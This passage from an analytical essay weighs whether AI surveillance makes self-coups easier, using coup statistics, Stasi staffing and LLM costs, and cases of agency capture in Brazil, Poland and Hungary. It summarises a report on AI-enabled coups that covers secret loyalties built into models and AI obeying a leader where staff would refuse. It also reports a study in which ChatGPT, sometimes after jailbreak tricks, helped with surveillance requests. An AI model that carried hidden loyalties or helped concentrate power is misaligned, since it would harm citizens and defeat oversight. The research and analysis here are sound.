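| Svolik, since the 2000s | 4 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Svolik, 1973–2018 | 88 | 46 | 26% |
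| Sudden, illegal seizures from elected governments since 1945 (rough estimate) | 37 | 50 | 68% |
| Svolik's earlier count, 1789–2008 | 27 | 55 | 102% |

The halving and any rise in takeovers are assumptions, not estimates of what AI surveillance has done or will do. The calculation also counts every breakdown as equally bad, although a junta that kills thousands is worse than an elected government that rigs the media.

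The 26 percent figure may also make the break-even point look too easy to reach, because surveillance might make no difference to gradual, popular takeovers. If it could help only one takeover in four, all 23 extra cases would have to come from the kind that accounts for 22 of the 88, so takeovers of that kind would have to slightly more than double. For someone who thinks surveillance matters only to sudden and secret seizures of power, the better guide is the 68 percent in the third row, which is hard to reach.

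### The value of preventing military coups

One objection is that preventing coups is a large gain in itself, which this comparison treats as a mere offset. There is some evidence that surveillance does prevent them. McMahon and Slantchev report that a 2012 statistical study by Powell found that measures against coups, including parallel armed forces and extensive domestic surveillance, reduce both the risk of a coup and the chance that one succeeds. Zhu finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether plotters try at all, so detection could prevent many coups without any arrests. McMahon and Slantchev's model also shows a further benefit, in that a ruler with less to fear from the army is freer to arm it properly against other enemies.

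This objection is very strong for young democracies. By Svolik's estimates, halving a new democracy's yearly coup risk would lower it by 1.5 percentage points. Surveillance would leave the country worse off only if it added more than that to the yearly risk of an executive takeover. In a democracy more than two decades old, halving the coup risk would lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point. The same system therefore gives an old democracy about a sixth of the protection, while the president who controls it may be just as dangerous.

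A fall in the worldwide number of coups would also overstate the benefit to democracy, because surveillance protects dictators too. Some of the coups it prevented would have replaced one dictator with another, and a few might have led to elections. Powell's result also does not separate the effect of surveillance from that of the other measures, so we cannot use it to estimate how many coups better software alone would stop. These limits do not make the gain small for a country like Niger or Mali. Opposing better detection there for fear of how the president might use it would mean accepting a high risk of a coup to avoid a presidential takeover that might never happen.

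### Self-coups that happen in the open

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that many incumbents who end democracy hardly bother to hide it. As Svolik points out, Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms before Freedom House downgraded it in 2019, and Erdoğan had led Turkey for more than a decade before it became Not Free in 2018. The opposition and the press in both countries complained loudly throughout. Everyone who could have stopped these leaders already knew enough to do so, and they would have learned little from a better detector, even an independent one.

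These cases lacked enforcement. Enforcement often needs several people to act together, and a president's surveillance can make that harder. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader and the captains who fight for that leader. If the captains can't communicate, a leader who cheats one of them loses only that captain's support. But if they meet regularly in a court, the cheated captain can complain to the others, and the leader may lose them all. Myerson sees such a court as the most basic constitutional check. A president who can tell which generals or officials have been talking to one another can dismiss them one at a time, before they can act together.

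Yet Myerson's main result shows that a leader without a court, where captains can talk to each other, can recruit fewer of them because they have less reason to trust the leader's promises. A president whose surveillance made allies afraid to talk to each other might have the same trouble finding accomplices for a self-coup.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, doubt that coordinating beliefs is the main problem. In their model of dictatorship, allies restrain a ruler only while they are strong enough to threaten rebellion credibly. Regular meetings of a council or legislature help by showing allies whether the ruler is keeping the bargain, but these institutions collapse once the balance of power shifts far enough toward the ruler. If they are right, keeping communication private would do little for officials who no longer control any troops,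 money or votes.

The objection largely succeeds for gradual takeovers backed by a loyal majority. Judges rule and legislators vote in public, so the president can learn who opposes the government without surveillance, although surveillance might still turn up material for blackmail. The argument about detection is stronger for sudden self-coups. The president may announce one on television, but the officers who would have to carry it out need to find out privately beforehand whether enough of the others would refuse.

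## What AI adds to a government's ability to watch people

Officers can sound one another out safely only while nobody is reading their messages. For most of the history of state surveillance, they had some protection because governments had too few people to read everything. Before a surveillance service can act, it has to collect messages, transcribe or translate them, read them, link them to people, and rank those people by how suspicious they look. Collecting became easy decades ago, because calls and emails pass through a small number of networks that can copy them automatically. AI changes the steps between collecting and acting, which had still required people.

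### Where the Stasi ran short of people

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had a very large staff and few effective legal limits, but it still could not read everything it could intercept. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the service's files, 2,192 officers worked on mail control in October 1989. They picked out letters by address or appearance, steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours, and recorded the links between senders and recipients in a card index. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, which works out to one mail control officer for every 7,300 people. The Stasi also had about 189,000 informers, or one for about every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*.

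By the 1980s, the Stasi used machines to open and reseal letters. According to an internal Stasi thesis, one person read about 800 letters a day. Arno Polzin, who cites the thesis in a reader on the Stasi published by the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archives, doubts that anyone could keep this up, because handwriting varied and the list of things to look for kept growing. The Leipzig office could process up to 1,000 letters a shift, but the Stasi lacked the staff to run such machines at full capacity across the country and assess the letters. In the late 1980s, it could have tapped at most 4,000 domestic calls at once, and it had far too few people to analyze that many.

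### What the same reading costs now

AI companies charge for their models by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) lists September 2026 prices for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, of 0.22 for input and 1.32 for output. The estimates here assume these are dollars per million tokens, the usual unit. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) lists December 2025 prices for OpenAI's older GPT-4o of $2.50 and $10.

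If all 2,192 officers had each read 800 letters a day, which is far more than they can have managed, they would have read about 1.75 million letters a day. We can allow 1,000 tokens for each letter and the model's instructions together, and 100 tokens for a summary.

A more ambitious state would read all messages and transcribed calls. Suppose each of the 16 million inhabitants produces 5,000 tokens of these a day, or about 3,750 words, and the model writes a 200-token note on each person. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 15 minutes a day for each inhabitant, so without the model the state would need half a million full-time readers, one for every 32 people.

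| Daily task | Human readers | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 million letters | 2,192 | $620 | $6,100 |
| 3,750 words from each of 16 million people | 500,000 | $22,000 | $232,000 |

The second task would cost about $8 million a year with Luna, or 50 cents per inhabitant. For a country the size of the United States, it would cost about $170 million a year. These figures exclude storage, call transcription, engineers, and the people who would check the results, and they cover only one reading of each text by the model.

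Careful reading costs more. In the paper on concrete, researchers used GPT-4o to extract data from 278 scientific publications, at an average of 257,000 input tokens and $1.17 per publication. A person working 21.6 minutes at $20 an hour would have cost an estimated $7.20, so the software was only about six times cheaper. At Luna's prices it would have been 57 times cheaper, if Luna could do the work equally well. An agency would probably use a cheap model to screen everyone and a better one to study the few people who stand out.

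Video is much more expensive to analyze. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, estimates in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that processing one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American security cameras would cost $30 billion a year. Patel assumes 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. At Luna's input price, the total would be nearly $70 billion. In a spoken version quoted by CEO Interviews, Patel expects the cost of a given level of ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would bring $30 billion down to $300 million in two years, though that trend could slow. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) priced the analysis of a month's video from 100 cameras and concluded that most organizations could not afford such work at large scale. But a national government has more money than most organizations,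 and it can use simpler software to discard frames in which nothing happens.

Patel also argues that a lack of manpower was the main obstacle to mass surveillance in the United States, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect data that people hand to banks, phone companies and email providers. That legal claim is too broad, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for extended records of a phone's location. But where no such rule applies, the shortage of staff may have protected privacy more than the law did.

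AI also lets officials search without knowing exactly what they are looking for. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, describes systems that answer plain-language questions about footage and can find a vehicle that was recently repainted or keeps passing the same spot. An investigator could just as easily ask which officers have begun visiting the same house. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, worry most about the chilling effect. Officers who merely believe that software reads all their messages may avoid discussing an illegal order, and so never find out how many of their colleagues would refuse it.

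### The Forethought report

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, is the best-known account of how a leader could use AI to seize power. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, cyber offense and weapons design, and identifies three dangers. Institutional leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could build secret loyalties into AI that survive testing. And a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

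Davidson and colleagues argue that governments often have legal powers they do not fully use because they lack the staff. Suppose that most businesses break some minor tax or licensing rule, and inspectors can check only one in fifty. A president who wants to punish the owner of an opposition newspaper has to send inspectors there specially, and people may notice. If AI checks every business, the president has a list of everyone's violations and can choose which to prosecute. Each case would be sound on its own, and people could see the bias only by comparing the cases with the violations that were not prosecuted. Davidson and colleagues call this selective enforcement, and they expect cheap AI labor to expand surveillance by easing the same staff shortage.

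Civil servants can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it, or report it. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a head of state who replaces them with loyal AI removes this check, and that the loss would be worst in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Davidson said in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that human officials have some ethical standards and don't want to support "really awful surveillance", whereas an AI system could follow the leader's instructions with far less resistance.

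In the calculation of the president's chances, this would push *a*, the probability that an agency acts on evidence against its own chief, toward zero. It would also reduce the number of people who have to know about the plan. If each of 20 accomplices has a 5 percent chance of refusing, having AI do the work of 15 of them would raise the chance that nobody exposes the plan from 36 to 77 percent.

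The report illustrates the danger with a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the courts allow it. In another scenario, a president with exclusive access to advanced AI wins elections by landslides, watches the population, selectively sues opponents, and stages a cyberattack that appears to come from abroad. The president uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

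Neither scenario is inevitable, even with very capable AI. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure on developers to make government systems obey both the law and their users, and a system that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better check than a frightened civil servant. But illegal orders are hard to define. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities disagree about what the law requires, and the president can feed the system a misleading account of events. Davidson and colleagues also think people may hesitate to let an AI overrule the commander in chief, which would by default favor the incumbent in disputed cases.

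### The proposed safeguards, and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues propose three sets of safeguards:

- **Rules for how governments may use AI.** AI should follow the law, and government systems should not serve partisan interests. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers would write such rules into the documents that specify a model's behavior and into their contracts with governments.
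- **Technical enforcement.** Developers would train models to refuse prohibited requests and log how people use them. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties with access to the training data and the inside of the model, and security would have to hold even against the company's own senior executives.
- **A wider distribution of power.** Companies would disclose what their models can do, and legislatures, courts and other independent bodies would get access to the same capabilities as the executive.

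The paper admits that there is "a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations", but gives several reasons to adopt the mitigations anyway. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Other powerful people would lose out if a safeguard were removed, so they might resist. Many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power only if it looked easy, so small obstacles could prevent many attempts.

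The point about opportunists is the most convincing because it holds even if the safeguards could not withstand a determined attack. The other two points depend on someone outside the executive being willing and able to object. The Turkish law that let the intelligence service collect data without judicial review shows that a leader with a loyal majority can remove a legal safeguard by passing a new law.

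A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, weakens the case for relying on suppliers. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep usage data, so a company may never learn that an agency has broken its terms. The article focuses less on future superhuman systems than on AI that governments already use, such as Anthropic's Claude, which the US military reportedly used in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It warns that AI could remove both refusals by staff and bureaucratic friction, the ordinary slowness of a large organization that gives opponents time to react.

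The article gives one reason to think automation could make an agency easier to control. AI systems write out their reasoning and leave records automatically, so other AI systems could search those records for misconduct and alert a court or a legislative committee. An analyst's private conversation with a minister leaves no such record. In principle this could raise *a*, but only if the alerts go to a body the president does not control. If the logs stay inside the agency, the president can use them to find out which employees have been asking awkward questions.

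Other replies suggest that the safeguards themselves could concentrate power. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* considers Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which the company at first gave only to selected defenders of important systems. The essay argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause serious disruption, and that restricting access leaves decisions of national importance to a few private actors. A commenter on the Alignment Forum page for *AI-enabled coups* raised the cynical possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders might respond to the threat by appointing their own allies to supervise AI companies. This is plausible, because the need to prevent a coup would give a president a strong pretext for taking control of an AI company.

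### What AI surveillance has done so far

The argument about reading messages does not depend on superhuman AI, and we have some evidence of what ordinary systems can do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how readily the public chatbot helps with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, researchers gave ChatGPT 110 requests, each in a fresh session without an account, and read every answer. Half the requests were plain instructions, and the other half used tricks known to get around a model's restrictions, such as a fictional setting or a claim of official authority.

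ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 66 percent overall. When the researchers repeated the 22 failed plain requests with a standard trick added, eight more succeeded. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as designing a social credit system, answering 11 of 12. It helped with 80 percent of requests to plan physical systems such as camera networks, and least often, at 44 percent, with disinformation and censorship. One plain request produced a program that silently records a Telegram group, extracts names and places, maps who is connected to whom, and ranks the ten most influential members. This is roughly what an agency would want if it suspected a group of officers was organizing. In another case, ChatGPT declined to help suppress dissidents but then described how a government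 would identify protest organizers from camera footage and phone metadata.

These percentages apply only to the chosen requests, because Hussain looked for a range of harmful outputs rather than a representative sample. Some of the requests, such as a camera network for a city, are ordinary engineering. The study also doesn't compare ChatGPT with a search engine or a hired programmer, so it cannot show how much the chatbot added. A national intelligence service already has engineers, so the help would matter more to a small police department, or to a president's aides who want to build something without telling the service. By contrast, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in an earlier test, Microsoft's Copilot readily suggested monitoring private communications indiscriminately but gave only generic advice on how to do it.

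Governments have gone beyond experiments. Hussain cites a February 2025 report by OpenAI on accounts that it traced to China and banned. According to the report, the users had ChatGPT debug a tool meant to find human rights protests on social media and pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems already in use: American license-plate cameras, British facial recognition vans, a Dutch welfare-fraud detector, an Israeli system for selecting military targets, a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang and facial recognition in the Moscow metro. It examines ten stages of each system's life, from the original idea to current use, and finds features that help authoritarian practices under every type of government. Moscow introduced its system as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and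 many past protesters reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. Amsterdam officials, however, scrapped the welfare-fraud detector after audits found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

This comparison shows how such systems work, but not how often they weaken democracy. The cases were chosen partly because they fitted categories of AI that can enable authoritarianism, and features that might protect against it were left for future work. The most useful finding for the argument about self-coups may be that these systems don't need highly capable models. The platform in Xinjiang gathers data with advanced image recognition, but fairly simple rules determine who is detained.

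Statistical evidence about whether surveillance protects a government comes mainly from autocracies. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of unrest in China with government purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and unrest then declined. People protest more in good weather, so the economists used weather to separate the technology's effect from other causes. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought the systems.

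In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that dictatorships with more digital repression, which includes censorship as well as surveillance, faced fewer protests. Dictatorships that survived from 2000 to 2017 also used more of it on average than those that collapsed. The survival comparison is weaker evidence that digital repression was the cause, because a capable state may be better at both building surveillance systems and surviving.

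Both studies suggest that these tools help incumbents against mass protests. Neither study offers much evidence on whether the tools help find a small group of plotters, or covers elected leaders whom courts and newspapers can still oppose. If the tools discourage protest under an elected president as well as they seem to in China, they would help a self-coup when the public might otherwise protest in large numbers.

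### Errors, and what a mediocre tool is good for

In the hypothetical army of 100,000, the software that caught 19 of 20 plotters also flagged about 1,000 loyal soldiers. Reading messages with AI costs little, so the agency can partly fix this by checking everyone it flagged again. If a second test is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, it leaves 18 plotters and about ten loyal soldiers, few enough for investigators to interview. But the mistakes are likely to be related. A soldier who constantly complains about the government will look suspicious in both emails and phone calls, so rereading them won't clear him.

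The data are poor too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites reports that American police databases are routinely outdated or wrong, and gives a 10 percent error margin for the Israeli targeting system, whose operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each target. Human review at that speed corrects very little. Software also cannot analyze conversations that nobody recorded, and a model trained on past plots would have few examples. The Cline Center's worldwide list has only 281 thwarted conspiracies since 1945.

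These limits protect the colonel more than they protect the president's opponents. A much worse tool might flag 70 percent of the people it should and wrongly flag 20 percent of everyone else. Used to find 20 plotters in the same army, it would be useless, because it would flag 14 of them along with about 20,000 loyal soldiers. But the president could use it to choose accomplices from 1,000 officers, of whom 200 would refuse an illegal order. The tool would flag 140 of the 200 and wrongly flag 160 loyal officers, but passing over those 160 would not hurt the president. Among the 700 unflagged officers, only 60 would refuse, or 8.6 percent instead of 20. If the president needs ten accomplices, the chance that none will refuse is 11 percent when picking at random from all 1,000 officers and 41 percent when picking at random from the unflagged ones.

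Selective enforcement is even easier, because the president already knows who the opponents are. The software only has to find some offense in a large set of records, and minor offenses are common.

### AI in the hands of everyone else

Journalists, courts and opposition parties can buy the same AI models as the government at the same prices. A newspaper can search a million leaked documents in a day, and a judge's staff could compare thousands of surveillance requests to see whether an agency keeps targeting one party. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) describes groups that already combine technical tools with monitoring, including Amnesty International, whose Mobile Verification Toolkit looks for traces of spyware on phones, and Doublethink Lab, which maps Chinese propaganda. Forethought wants legislatures and courts to adopt AI faster so that they can keep up with the agencies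 they oversee.

How much this offsets the executive's advantage depends on what limited each side before. Intelligence agencies had more messages than they could read, so automated reading removes their main constraint. Journalists and legislators more often lack the documents, and AI will not get them a classified order, although it makes a single leak more dangerous for the president. They also have less money. George and Klaus find that projects led by governments and technology companies tend to have more resources than those led by civil society, and to achieve larger effects sooner.

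Tools that keep messages private may help more than tools for analysis, because they stop the agency from getting the text. Forethought recommends them to protect people who organize against a takeover, but warns that they can also shield collusion. For example, officers could use them to coordinate a refusal of an illegal order, but a colonel could also use them to recruit for a coup.

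## How executives gain control of intelligence and police agencies

A president who wants to use an agency against opponents needs people inside it who will run the searches, whatever software the agency owns, and formal command doesn't guarantee their cooperation. Agency capture means using a public agency for the personal or party ends of the leader who directs it. Governments in Brazil, Poland and Hungary all achieved some form of agency capture without AI.

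### The steps of agency capture

Capture usually combines several steps, most of which use powers that the leader or the agency's chief lawfully holds.

| Step | Legal power | Who could block it | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a loyal chief | Appointment and dismissal | A legislature that confirms appointments; courts | Personal ties to the leader; a predecessor dismissed without good reason |
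| Remove or move career staff | Transfers, secondments, reorganizations | Courts, civil service tribunals | Early retirements, lawsuits, newcomers in key posts |
| Create a parallel unit | The chief's internal orders, or none at all | Inspectors; staff who refuse | Very little before a leak |
| Widen the mandate | Laws and decrees | Legislature, constitutional court | New rules in the official gazette |
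| Starve or replace internal watchdogs | Budgets and dismissals | Legislature, courts | Vacant posts, reports that stop appearing |

Appointments are easy to see, and courts can sometimes stop them. In April 2020, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed the head of the federal police and chose Alexandre Ramagem to replace him. Ramagem had run Bolsonaro's personal security after Bolsonaro was stabbed during the 2018 campaign, and had led Abin, the national intelligence agency, since July 2019. The justice minister resigned, accusing Bolsonaro of trying to interfere in police investigations. OCCRP's *Brazil* reports that Bolsonaro responded by asking whose friend he should pick.

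Brazilian law let President Bolsonaro choose the head of the federal police. An opposition party sued over his choice, arguing that he was using a lawful power for an improper purpose (Moraes, 2020). Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court suspended the appointment, writing that the federal police "is not an intelligence agency of the Presidency", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Brazil Top Court Suspends Federal Police Chief’s Nomination*.

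Within a week Bolsonaro had appointed someone else, whom China Daily (2020) describes as a close aide of Ramagem's at Abin. The decree withdrawing Ramagem's appointment, reprinted by Congresso em Foco, also cancelled his departure from Abin, so the court's decision in effect sent him back to the intelligence agency, where police would later say he was running a secret unit. A police officer later accused of plotting to keep Bolsonaro in power said that Moraes deserved beheading for the decision, in a recording that the Ministério Público Federal, Brazil's federal prosecution service, presented at trial.

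A conviction does not always end a loyalist's career. In March 2015 a Polish court sentenced Mariusz Kamiński to three years in prison for abusing his powers as head of the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau. President Andrzej Duda, a political ally, pardoned him that November before an appeal court could rule, and Kamiński joined the new government as coordinator of the secret services.

A leader can get around career staff without dismissing them. One way is to bring in people on secondment, a temporary posting from another service, who then owe their position to the chief. Another is to place intelligence officers in ordinary departments. IHU (2020) describes how Bolsonaro's government put an Abin officer in charge of relations with NGOs and publicly identified the officer only by the number 910004. An NGO sued, and a federal court suspended the appointment in June 2020. A month later the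 government appointed the same officer again, this time by name.

Widening an agency's mandate usually takes a law or decree, which gives opponents something to challenge. In August 2020, Brazil's Supreme Court restricted the data that other government bodies could give Abin. Justice Edson Fachin restated the rule in a later case, writing that each transfer needs a formal procedure and a system that records who gained access (Fachin, 2023). An opposition legislator quoted by Brasil de Fato hoped the 2020 ruling would prevent Bolsonaro from using Abin as a "parallel" information agency.

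Weakening internal watchdogs is less noticeable, because outsiders rarely see which investigations have stopped. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside US federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone.

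### The parallel unit at Abin

The court's data-sharing rule covered transfers from other agencies, but Abin already had a tool that did not depend on them. FirstMile, made by an Israeli company, uses the phone network to locate a mobile phone from its number. Abin acquired it in late 2018, before Bolsonaro took office. According to *Sustentação oral* (2025), the prosecution's oral argument in one of the coup trials, Abin staff used it from April 16, 2019, to April 27, 2021. The prosecution accepts that the agency had authorized the tool but alleges that staff used it for purposes unrelated to intelligence work.

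A login used by Giancarlo Gomes Rodrigues, an army sergeant, accounts for 887 searches, about eight a week. Rodrigues worked under Marcelo Bormevet, a federal police officer, who sent him the names of targets on WhatsApp. The prosecution describes an obsessive focus on electronic voting and Supreme Court justices. A three-page file dated August 2, 2021, covers the owners and political donations of a company that made some of Brazil's voting machines. Ramagem admitted requesting research and said it had confirmed no suspicions. On August 5, Bormevet and Rodrigues discussed how to attack an aide to one of the justices, and how to supply a résumé for someone who had tweeted about hacked voting machines. The prosecution says the unit passed such material to fake or friendly social media accounts, which kept the politicians who benefited at a distance.

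By then, nobody at Abin had used the phone tracker FirstMile for three months. The prosecution considers this irrelevant because the pair had access to other databases and used services, paid for in dollars or euros, that concealed their activity when they looked into sensitive targets. But the campaign against the electoral system evidently did not depend on FirstMile.

The public learned about FirstMile from the newspaper *O Globo* in March 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office. Police then searched homes and offices, and much of what they found became evidence about the attempt to overturn the 2022 election. Brazilian law calls that crime a coup d'état, but it was an attempted self-coup because Bolsonaro was president at the time. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted him by four votes to one, and his sentence is 27 years and three months. Under a ruling in Moraes (2025), one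 vote to acquit was not enough to allow the type of further appeal at issue. A 2026 law on prison regimes and sentence reductions may affect how much of such sentences people serve, but Advocacia-Geral da União, the government's legal office, lists four Supreme Court challenges to it.

The court convicted Ramagem in the same case. Voters had elected him to the lower house of Congress in 2022, and the house had tried to suspend his prosecution. Correio da Manhã (2025) reports that the justices allowed a suspension only for crimes committed after the authorities certified his election that December, so it did not cover most of the alleged plot. In October 2025 a majority of the justices convicted Bormevet, Rodrigues and five others. Brasil de Fato's *Supreme Court forms majority to convict members of the ‘fourth core’* (2025) reports that the majority found the group had spread false information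 about the election and used Abin to spy on political opponents.

In December 2025 the court also convicted the former head of the federal highway police and the Justice Ministry's former director of intelligence, Correio Braziliense's *STF condena núcleo 2 do golpe* (2025) reports. Prosecutors argued that the ministry had mapped places where Bolsonaro's opponent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, did well in the first round, and that the highway police then held up voters there on runoff day.

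### What remains alleged in Brazil

The verdicts establish that members of Abin spied on opponents and spread falsehoods as part of the effort to keep Bolsonaro in power. Many of the best-known details come only from the police, who say that the unit monitored journalists, Supreme Court justices and leading members of Congress, and tried to tie two of the justices to a criminal gang. Congresso em Foco also lists among the targets an environmental official who had led operations against illegal mining. Gonet Branco (2026), a filing by the prosecutor general, still describes the systematic tracking of phones as an allegation, using the Portuguese conditional.

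It is also not fully settled who gave the orders. The police's final report, described in Correio Braziliense (2025), names Jair Bolsonaro and his son Carlos, then a city councilor in Rio de Janeiro, as the leaders. Carlos Bolsonaro calls the accusations a dirty narrative invented by the press, and Ramagem also denies wrongdoing. The police recommended charges against 36 people but left out Jair Bolsonaro, who was already on trial for belonging to the same criminal organization.

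*Abin paralela* (Revedilho, 2026) reports that Moraes divided these 37 people into three groups in July 2026. He closed the inquiry into Bolsonaro, Ramagem, Bormevet and Rodrigues because the court had already tried them on the same facts. He sent the cases of 28 others, including Carlos Bolsonaro, to the ordinary federal courts. He dropped the case against five officials who had served at Abin under the next government, including its head, whom the police had accused of obstructing the investigation. He found that the police had offered generic conclusions without specifying what each person did, according to Crítica's *Moraes arquiva investigação contra Bolsonaro no caso Abin Paralela* (2026).

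The scandal and the self-coup attempt therefore only partly overlap. Gonet Branco calls the diversion of the intelligence service an important stage of Bolsonaro's authoritarian project, but says the remaining offenses are mostly breaches of official duty with no immediate link to that project. The police also suspect irregularities in the purchase of FirstMile, but these, if they happened, may have been ordinary corruption.

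One can reasonably object to how Brazil reached these verdicts, because Moraes oversaw the investigation and led the trials despite being an alleged target of the unit. Justice Luiz Fux dissented in both the Bolsonaro and Bormevet cases, and in the Bormevet case he found no conclusive evidence tying the parallel unit to the crimes. The defendants' own messages and the record of searches strongly suggest that something improper happened at Abin. But they are not enough to show that the unit's work in 2021 was an early stage of a plot carried out at the end of 2022, and a court without a personal stake would have been more convincing on that point.

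### Pegasus in Poland and Hungary

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can locate a phone, copy its messages and photographs, and switch on its microphone, often without the owner having to click on anything.

Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau (CBA) bought the Pegasus spyware in 2017 with 25 million zloty, roughly $7 million, from a Justice Ministry fund meant largely for victims of crime. State auditors found the payment the following year, which was one of the first outward signs of the purchase. In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had used Pegasus to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, when he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages during the campaign. The governing Law and Justice party won the election, but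 it is not known whether the messages changed many votes.

Polish law required the prosecutor general and a court to consent to such surveillance, and judges did approve it. But the agency's applications didn't disclose that it would use Pegasus, so a judge who thought they were approving a wiretap could have been letting the agency copy years of stored messages.

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023. In April 2024, the new prosecutor general told parliament that three services, including military counterintelligence, had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The new government accepted that many of them were legitimate targets. A parliamentary committee began questioning former officials, but several refused to appear, citing a Constitutional Tribunal ruling that the committee was unlawful. The committee disregarded the ruling because it disputed the standing of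 some of the tribunal's judges, whom the previous parliament had chosen.

The former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, defends the purchase of Pegasus as a way to fight criminals. In November 2025 parliament lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could bring charges over the fund, including the money for Pegasus. He was already in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government granted him asylum in January 2026.

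In Hungary, the agencies often needed no court approval because the law lets the justice minister authorize secret surveillance on national security grounds. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2016 that this arrangement gave too little protection against abuse. In July 2021, an international group of news organizations reported on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected as possible targets. About 300 were Hungarian, and forensic tests found NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phones of two investigative journalists, Szabolcs Panyi and András Szabó. That November, a senior member of Orbán's party admitted that the Interior Ministry had bought the spyware.

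Hungary's data protection authority and prosecution service both investigated the matter and reported in 2022 that they had found nothing unlawful. They may have been right about the law. If a minister's signature is enough, an investigator can confirm that the minister signed without asking whether a reporter was a threat to national security. Looking for broken rules is therefore less likely to reveal capture in Hungary than in Brazil.

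Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. The new government controls the ministries that hold the signed authorizations, and it has no reason to protect the people who signed them. Poland was in roughly the same position at the start of 2024. The findings of any new inquiry will deserve some caution too, because the new government has a motive to embarrass its predecessor.

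### What follows from capture without AI

These cases support the premise that incumbents direct the agencies that detect conspiracies, although gaining that control took some work. Bolsonaro had to bring in people he trusted and lost a public fight over one of them. The cases give less support to the premise about AI. Rodrigues averaged eight FirstMile searches a week, and three Polish services together used Pegasus on about a hundred people a year. At that scale, a person can choose every target. A leader mainly needs a few willing officers, and AI won't provide a loyal chief or a compliant minister.

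AI could reduce the number of people who witness a captured unit's work. Members of the unit at Abin, Brazil's intelligence agency, had to exchange instructions on WhatsApp, and those messages helped convict them. One officer using a model to compile the dossiers would have had fewer messages to send. So the danger from AI is greatest in an agency that a leader has already captured.

All three governments also lost elections: Bolsonaro's narrowly in 2022, Law and Justice's in 2023, and Orbán's in 2026. This is some evidence that spying on critics doesn't make an incumbent secure, but the evidence is limited because losing office also exposes such spying. Most of what we know about Abin and the CBA comes from investigations that began or gained access to files after a change of government. In Hungary, official inquiries found no wrongdoing while Orbán governed. Leaders who captured their agencies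 and kept power would mostly be missing from the record, so we can't infer from these three defeats how often capture works.

The purpose of surveillance also affects how much it helps in a self-coup. In Brazil and Poland the documented political uses were mainly to find or manufacture embarrassing material, which might help a leader win an election but is of limited use in seizing power. On December 21, 2022, Bormevet asked Rodrigues whether the president had signed the decree yet, and Rodrigues replied that he hadn't and that the wait was hard. By then two of the three armed forces commanders had refused to take part. A civilian agency focused on judges and voting machines was poorly placed to predict their refusal. To know in advance which officers would obey, a president would need a service inside the armed forces, such as South Korea's counterintelligence command.

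## Watching officers and officials for loyalty in South Korea and Peru

Loyalty screening means collecting information on officers and officials to predict whom they would obey. It matters to a president planning a self-coup because most failed self-coups fail when military and party elites defect, as Chin and Wright found in Asia Times. The president can't just ask people whether they are loyal, because an officer who opposes an illegal order has good reason to hide it until enough colleagues have refused that it is safe to join them.

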